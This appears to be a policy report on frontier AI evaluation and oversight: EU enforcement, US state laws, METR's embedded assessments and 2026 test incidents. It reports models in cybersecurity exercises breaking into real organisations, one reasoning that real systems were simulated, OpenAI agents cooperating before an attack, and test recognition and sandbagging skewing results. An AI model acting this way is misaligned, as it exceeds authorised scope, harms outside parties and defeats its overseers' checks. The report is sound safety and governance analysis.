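Published work suggests a gap in safeguard testing. Nasr and colleagues cite 2025 publications by xAI and by Meta's Llama team as examples of evaluations that reuse fixed sets of known attacks. Both companies may have done other tests or improved their methods since. But a signatory that relies on its safeguards to justify release would struggle to defend a fixed set of attacks as a state-of-the-art test under adversarial pressure.

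The code lets developers choose their own risk tiers, safety margin and level of acceptable risk, as long as they give written reasons. Two companies could therefore test equally capable models and reach opposite decisions. Readers could see the difference if public summaries had to include at least the developer's threshold, the hours attackers spent and how often they succeeded.

### Cost and secrecy

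Developers can reasonably object that all this is slow and expensive. If eight people spend 20 business days on each of the four compulsory risks, the total is 640 working days, or about three years of one person's time. A company that trains frontier models can afford that, but it is a serious burden for a small company. The delay may matter more than the wages if a competitor releases its model first.

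Samwald and colleagues address part of this objection by making the assessment proportionate to the risk and allowing providers to reuse earlier work that still applies. They also encourage companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. Smaller companies may give less detail in their reports and can ask the AI Office for support. A new frontier model still faces a delay, but testing an earlier version during training can shorten it.

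Secrecy is a stronger objection in one respect, because a version of a model that doesn't refuse requests would be dangerous if stolen, and every outside tester with access creates another opportunity for theft. The chapter therefore requires outside evaluators to have suitable security and to protect confidential information. When they study a model after release, providers may have them work on the provider's premises or hardware. Article 55 also applies the Act's confidentiality rules to the information that authorities receive, including trade secrets.

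The code also protects evaluators from the provider. A provider may not store or analyse their test material without permission, which helps keep the tests out of later training data. When evaluators research a model after its release, the provider may not retaliate against those who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

These safeguards address the secrecy objection reasonably well when the reader is the AI Office. They are also a good reason not to publish instructions for a successful attack, but they do not justify withholding the number of attackers or successes, because a criminal learns almost nothing from a figure like "11 of 60".

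### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now request information and access to a model for its own evaluations, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

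The AI Office still prefers to begin with technical discussions and use formal powers only when these are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. This approach makes sense for honest disagreements about test design, but it gives providers little reason to hurry if they expect more discussions before any formal action.

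The first formal requests for information followed on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

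Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, gave more detail in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some providers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue another and then fine it for failing to answer.

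Engineers can use these questions to decide which records to prepare first. A company should be able to list the evaluators it approached, the model versions they could use, how many days they had, and each recommendation with the response to it. This information will be much harder to collect after a request arrives, because the people who made the decisions may have left.

The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations during tests. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes this as an investigation that raises questions about how far the Act reaches. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

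It is unclear whether the AI Office can punish a failure during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption puts testing beyond the Office's powers, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reports doubts about how far those powers extend.

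But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The code also covers the period before release. The Commission's case would be stronger if the model, or a version of it, was already on the market. If a prototype never went on sale, the Commission would find it hard to argue that the exemption doesn't apply, even if the prototype caused damage.

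In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how they had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Citing Bloomberg's sources, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

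The Commission has spoken more firmly than it has acted. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that in September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. Recalling a model that thousands of businesses may rely on would be extreme, so the power to evaluate models is likely to be more useful in ordinary cases.

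Campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament called for more independent checking in an open letter that Uuk describes. They argue that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing and evaluation results. This criticism is convincing because a model can score low when the test is weak, not only when the model is.

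The AI Office could start by running 20 tasks from a developer's evaluation on the model version with the fewest safeguards, using ten times as much computing as the developer did. If the success rate rose from 5% to 30%, the developer's test would probably have missed much of the model's ability. The AI Office could also check the scoring without running the model, because the code already allows it to request a larger random sample of inputs and outputs.

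## Frontier developers, outside assessors and the test accidents of 2026

The EU code lists what an evaluation of a powerful model must include. In the United States, the companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers, mostly write that list themselves. State laws require them to publish it and follow it, and outside assessors have begun to check parts of the evaluations from inside the companies. In 2026, some of the tests caused harm when models assigned to attack practice networks reached real organisations' systems.

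### Laws that enforce the developer's own framework

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and use outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophe, roughly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

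Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although the law does not prescribe a test or a pass mark. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and describe the role of any outside evaluators. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the reasoning behind this design. AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to know which rules will work, so the state lets companies design their own practices, collects evidence about those practices and gives public bodies the power to verify companies' claims.

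The weakness of a precise commitment is that it is easier to break than a vague one. A developer whose framework requires 20 days of cyberattack tests on every new model violates it by releasing a model after 12, whereas almost nothing would violate a requirement for "appropriate testing".

Anthropic has its own detailed safety policy and wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" for SB 53. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised the second document as weaker and said it had no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. It is reasonable for a company to want room to change its tests, but the document a state can enforce may then be less demanding than the one customers read.

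New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law but requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The New York act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to assess large developers.

Illinois went further on audits. Its SB 315 requires frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year and sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group that offered input on the bill's wording, compares these auditors to the accounting firms that check company finances.

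Two new California laws regulate AI auditors. SB 813 has a state agency convene groups to write standards for them, and AB 1405 bars anyone not on a state register from offering AI audits. Virginia is studying a licence for auditors.

The comparison with accountants is limited because they check a company's books against agreed rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies also rarely make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could prove true or false. An Illinois auditor can therefore check fairly easily whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but will struggle to judge whether those tests were enough.

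### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contained four commitments and no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on dates in December. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

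The accord is voluntary and sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet seen a model. The roadmap matters more to engineers, because outsiders can later compare a public date for a named control with what the company did.

### What assessors may see and publish

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has access similar to an employee's and publishes its own risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto these reports but can require narrow redactions. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture. Its other evaluators have less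 access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a set scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large product of this access, estimates how much faster the company is improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free in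 the analysis.

METR found that scores on Anthropic's internal index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the information could accelerate other developers.

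METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Every assessor should ask for the same term, since without it readers cannot tell whether a report is complete or missing its most important evidence.

The assessment had limits besides redaction. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. It did so midway, before METR had reached any conclusion on the check. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a role with Anthropic, received a job offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

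These details support part of the criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which was published before the October announcement. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

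The charge about closeness is serious, but METR has been critical in its published conclusions. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote of an earlier Anthropic report on automated research that "we do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". In November, reviewing the August edition, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

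The point about authority is harder to answer because METR can publish a disagreement but, unlike a bank supervisor, has no legal power to delay a release or insist on a check that Anthropic has dropped. The test of effective challenge that banks apply to their validators would work here too, by asking whether an assessment has ever changed a model or its use.

### METR's October review of the misalignment claims

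METR's clearest statement on what the evidence can support concerns misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims or acts in ways its developer does not want. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from this is low. The argument is a chain of eight claims, including these:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.
- Expected harm from the misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
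- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has not noticed, is very unlikely.
- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other controls would probably prevent it in most of the cases considered.

Some claims rest on tests of the models and others on judgement, such as the claim that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong. The report acknowledges that models may have stronger hidden abilities and recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

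Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer wants.

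The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited becomes weaker with every more capable model, whereas safeguards can improve along with the models. A developer that relies on limited ability has to repeat the assessment for each release, and at some point it will have to show that its safeguards and training are sufficient.

Jurkovic and colleagues found that the evidence could not yet show this. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic gave them but withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

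METR's review was relatively light and based solely on the internal version of the report. Its terms were agreed before the October arrangement. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and changed no conclusions. In its review of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had also used its own measurements of the model. A reviewer with only the developer's document can find gaps in the argument but cannot find results that the developer failed to measure.

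METR agreed with this review's conclusion but rejected much of the case for it, so quoting either judgment alone could mislead. An engineer who commissions a review should therefore ask separately whether the reviewer thinks the system is safe enough and whether the evidence in the file would have been different if the system were not safe enough.

### Tests that reached real organisations

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth incident.

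All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of secret information on another machine. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside partner, Irregular, had an open connection to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also set no limit on where a model could look for the secret. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products, because the purpose was to measure their full ability.

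| Model | What happened outside the test | Response to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target and reached a database of real records | It recognised that the company was real, treated it as part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and gained access to a security company's data | It reasoned that the setting was simulated and continued |
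| Internal research model | It broke into another organisation's systems when it could not reach its intended target | It eventually concluded that they were real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this incident in the same depth |

Anthropic was slow to detect the incidents. On 23 July it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began reviewing 141,006 test runs. The next day it found three incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations involved. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, only in August because its first search had missed a set of records.

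Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found no further case of similar severity.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It also praised its newest model, an internal one, for stopping. Anthropic withdrew much of this in its fuller assessment, which found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran the internal model from points in the same exercise, it usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have relied on what a model wrote to make such strong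 claims about what it believed.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave its first explanation to Congress in a letter, blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later backed away from that explanation. A team under pressure to disclose quickly can avoid this problem by reporting what happened, who was affected and what it has stopped, without yet naming a cause.

In the OpenAI case, the models escaped from an environment that was supposed to be closed, whereas Claude used a connection that someone had left open. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also communicated and cooperated before the attack. In August, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

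In a third kind of accident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Running a dangerous test safely

Anthropic has since hardened its test environments, expanded its monitoring and set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. It concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system that runs its models. The incidents suggest five duties for an engineer who plans such a test.

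**Teams should verify that the test network is isolated.** Two companies assumed that the environment was closed, and neither checked. Before every run, a script on the test machine should try to reach an outside server that the team controls, by every route the machine could use. If the server receives anything, the run should not start. The team should repeat the check during the run, because settings can change. Someone other than the person who built the environment should sign the result. To avoid confusion with real companies, engineers can give fictional targets addresses ending in ".test" or ".example", which the internet's naming rules reserve for such purposes. The instructions should list the systems the model may attack. Anthropic thinks such a list alone would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

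To limit the damage if isolation fails, the test machine should hold no password, key or payment method that works anywhere else, and its own accounts should expire when the run ends. Anthropic had partly done this by running the tests on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data, and none of the four incidents involved either.

Monitoring test runs live is more effective than spot-checking them afterwards. The runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a prompt alert would have left plenty of time to intervene. Six of the 141,006 runs in the first review involved an attack on a real organisation, so a reviewer who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six.

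An automatic alert on any connection to an address outside the approved list is inexpensive and does not depend on how the model explains its actions. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reviews a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's account that the setting was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the same behaviour.

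Each shift needs a named person with the authority and the technical means to cut the connection without asking a manager. The team should rehearse this and decide in advance which alerts stop a single run and which stop the whole programme. The Opus 4.6 incident followed a failed attempt to abort the task, so an exercise should also give the model a command that ends the run and reports that the task is impossible.

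Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days after finding the first incidents, though it was still trying to reach one of them when it published its report. A team can save time by preparing a message in advance and keeping the network logs that a victim's security staff will need.

The law may not require any of this notification to go to a state regulator. As enacted, SB 53 limits reportable incidents mainly to those involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so an incident that exposed several hundred records would probably not qualify. Ziosi argues that California will have to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A test that breaks into an outside organisation should be reportable whatever the damage, because a small accident can reveal the same fault as a large one.

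### Models that recognise a test

Better containment would have prevented Anthropic's incidents but would not have made the test results more reliable. A passing result is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside the test, and developers have growing evidence that it may not.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *p* of the situations that it treats as real and a share *q* of those that it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, the measured failure rate is

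*m* = (1 − *r*)*p* + *rq*

With *p* = 5%, *q* = 0 and *r* = 90%, the measured rate is only 0.5%, and the model has a 22% chance of getting through 300 independent tests without a failure. By the rule of three, an engineer would then conclude that the failure rate is below about 1%. But that bound applies to *m*. If the model never misbehaves in a test it recognises, the bound on *p* is 1% divided by (1 − *r*):

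| Share of tests the model recognises | Upper bound on failures in real use after 300 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 100%, so the test shows nothing |

More tests of the same kind lower the bound on *m* but do not reveal *r*. Engineers can estimate *r* by asking the model whether it is in a test or by reading its reasoning, but a model does not always write down what affects its behaviour.

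Anthropic's incidents show that a model can mistake a real setting for a test. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while its written reasoning described them as simulated. The usual worry is that a model behaves well because it recognises a test, but a model that treats harmful actions in a test as acceptable can also be dangerous if it wrongly concludes that it is in one.

Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise to measure this. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the 30% could mean that they are still reckless or that they recognised an exercise. Anthropic is cautious about what the figure implies for real use.

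A more informative method is to change one cue at a time and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic's researchers reran the incidents from chosen points with edited evidence. Clues that the attack was unauthorised made Claude Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed. Stronger hints that the setting was real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A single pass-or-fail result would not have distinguished these two faults, which need different corrections.

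The same method can reveal sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Suppose testers give a model the same 200 coding tasks twice, described once as routine work and once as a test of dangerous abilities. If it completes 30% of the tasks under the first description and only 18% under the second, a lack of ability cannot explain the difference.

If the developer required stronger safeguards for any model that completed 25% of the tasks, whether this model needed them would depend only on the description. A test of dangerous abilities should therefore include the same tasks under several descriptions, and the developer should compare the highest score with its threshold.

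Anthropic admits that its testing before release did not detect misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has now added one but expects that other gaps remain.

### Company frameworks or government tests?

Frontier developers have a reasonable case for writing their own frameworks. They know their models best, and no one inside or outside the companies has a reliable test for misalignment that a law could prescribe. A fixed test would also become a training target, as China's question banks can. Outside assessors can respond to what they find. For example, METR's criticism of Anthropic's argument was more useful than another benchmark score would have been.

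But the present arrangement depends heavily on the companies' consent. They decide who gets access, agree the scope, and can withhold evidence from the public. Anthropic's redactions may have been justified, since publishing the redacted material could have helped competitors move faster. Dropping a check on how the company divides its computing power is harder to accept, because an assessor could have reported whether the company's statements were accurate while keeping the details confidential.

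Handing every test to a government would create other problems. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models' capabilities but decided not to publish it, as Hiscott and colleagues report. Keeping test questions secret is useful, but keeping the whole framework secret prevents outsiders from judging whether it tests the right things. The government could publish its methods and thresholds and hide only the questions. Public testers also need the same precautions as companies, as the UK institute's accident shows.

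The law should set the requirements that do not depend on unsettled science. It could give an accredited assessor the right to choose the scope of an assessment, require companies to state publicly what they redacted, and make accidents during tests reportable within days. Illinois has made a start by requiring a yearly audit. The law should leave the content of misalignment tests open for now. Public bodies should run some of their own tests on the same models so that companies and the assessors they choose are not the only source of evidence.

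Containment does not require better science either. Engineers have known for decades how to isolate a network, and an inspector could check in an afternoon whether a test machine can reach the internet.
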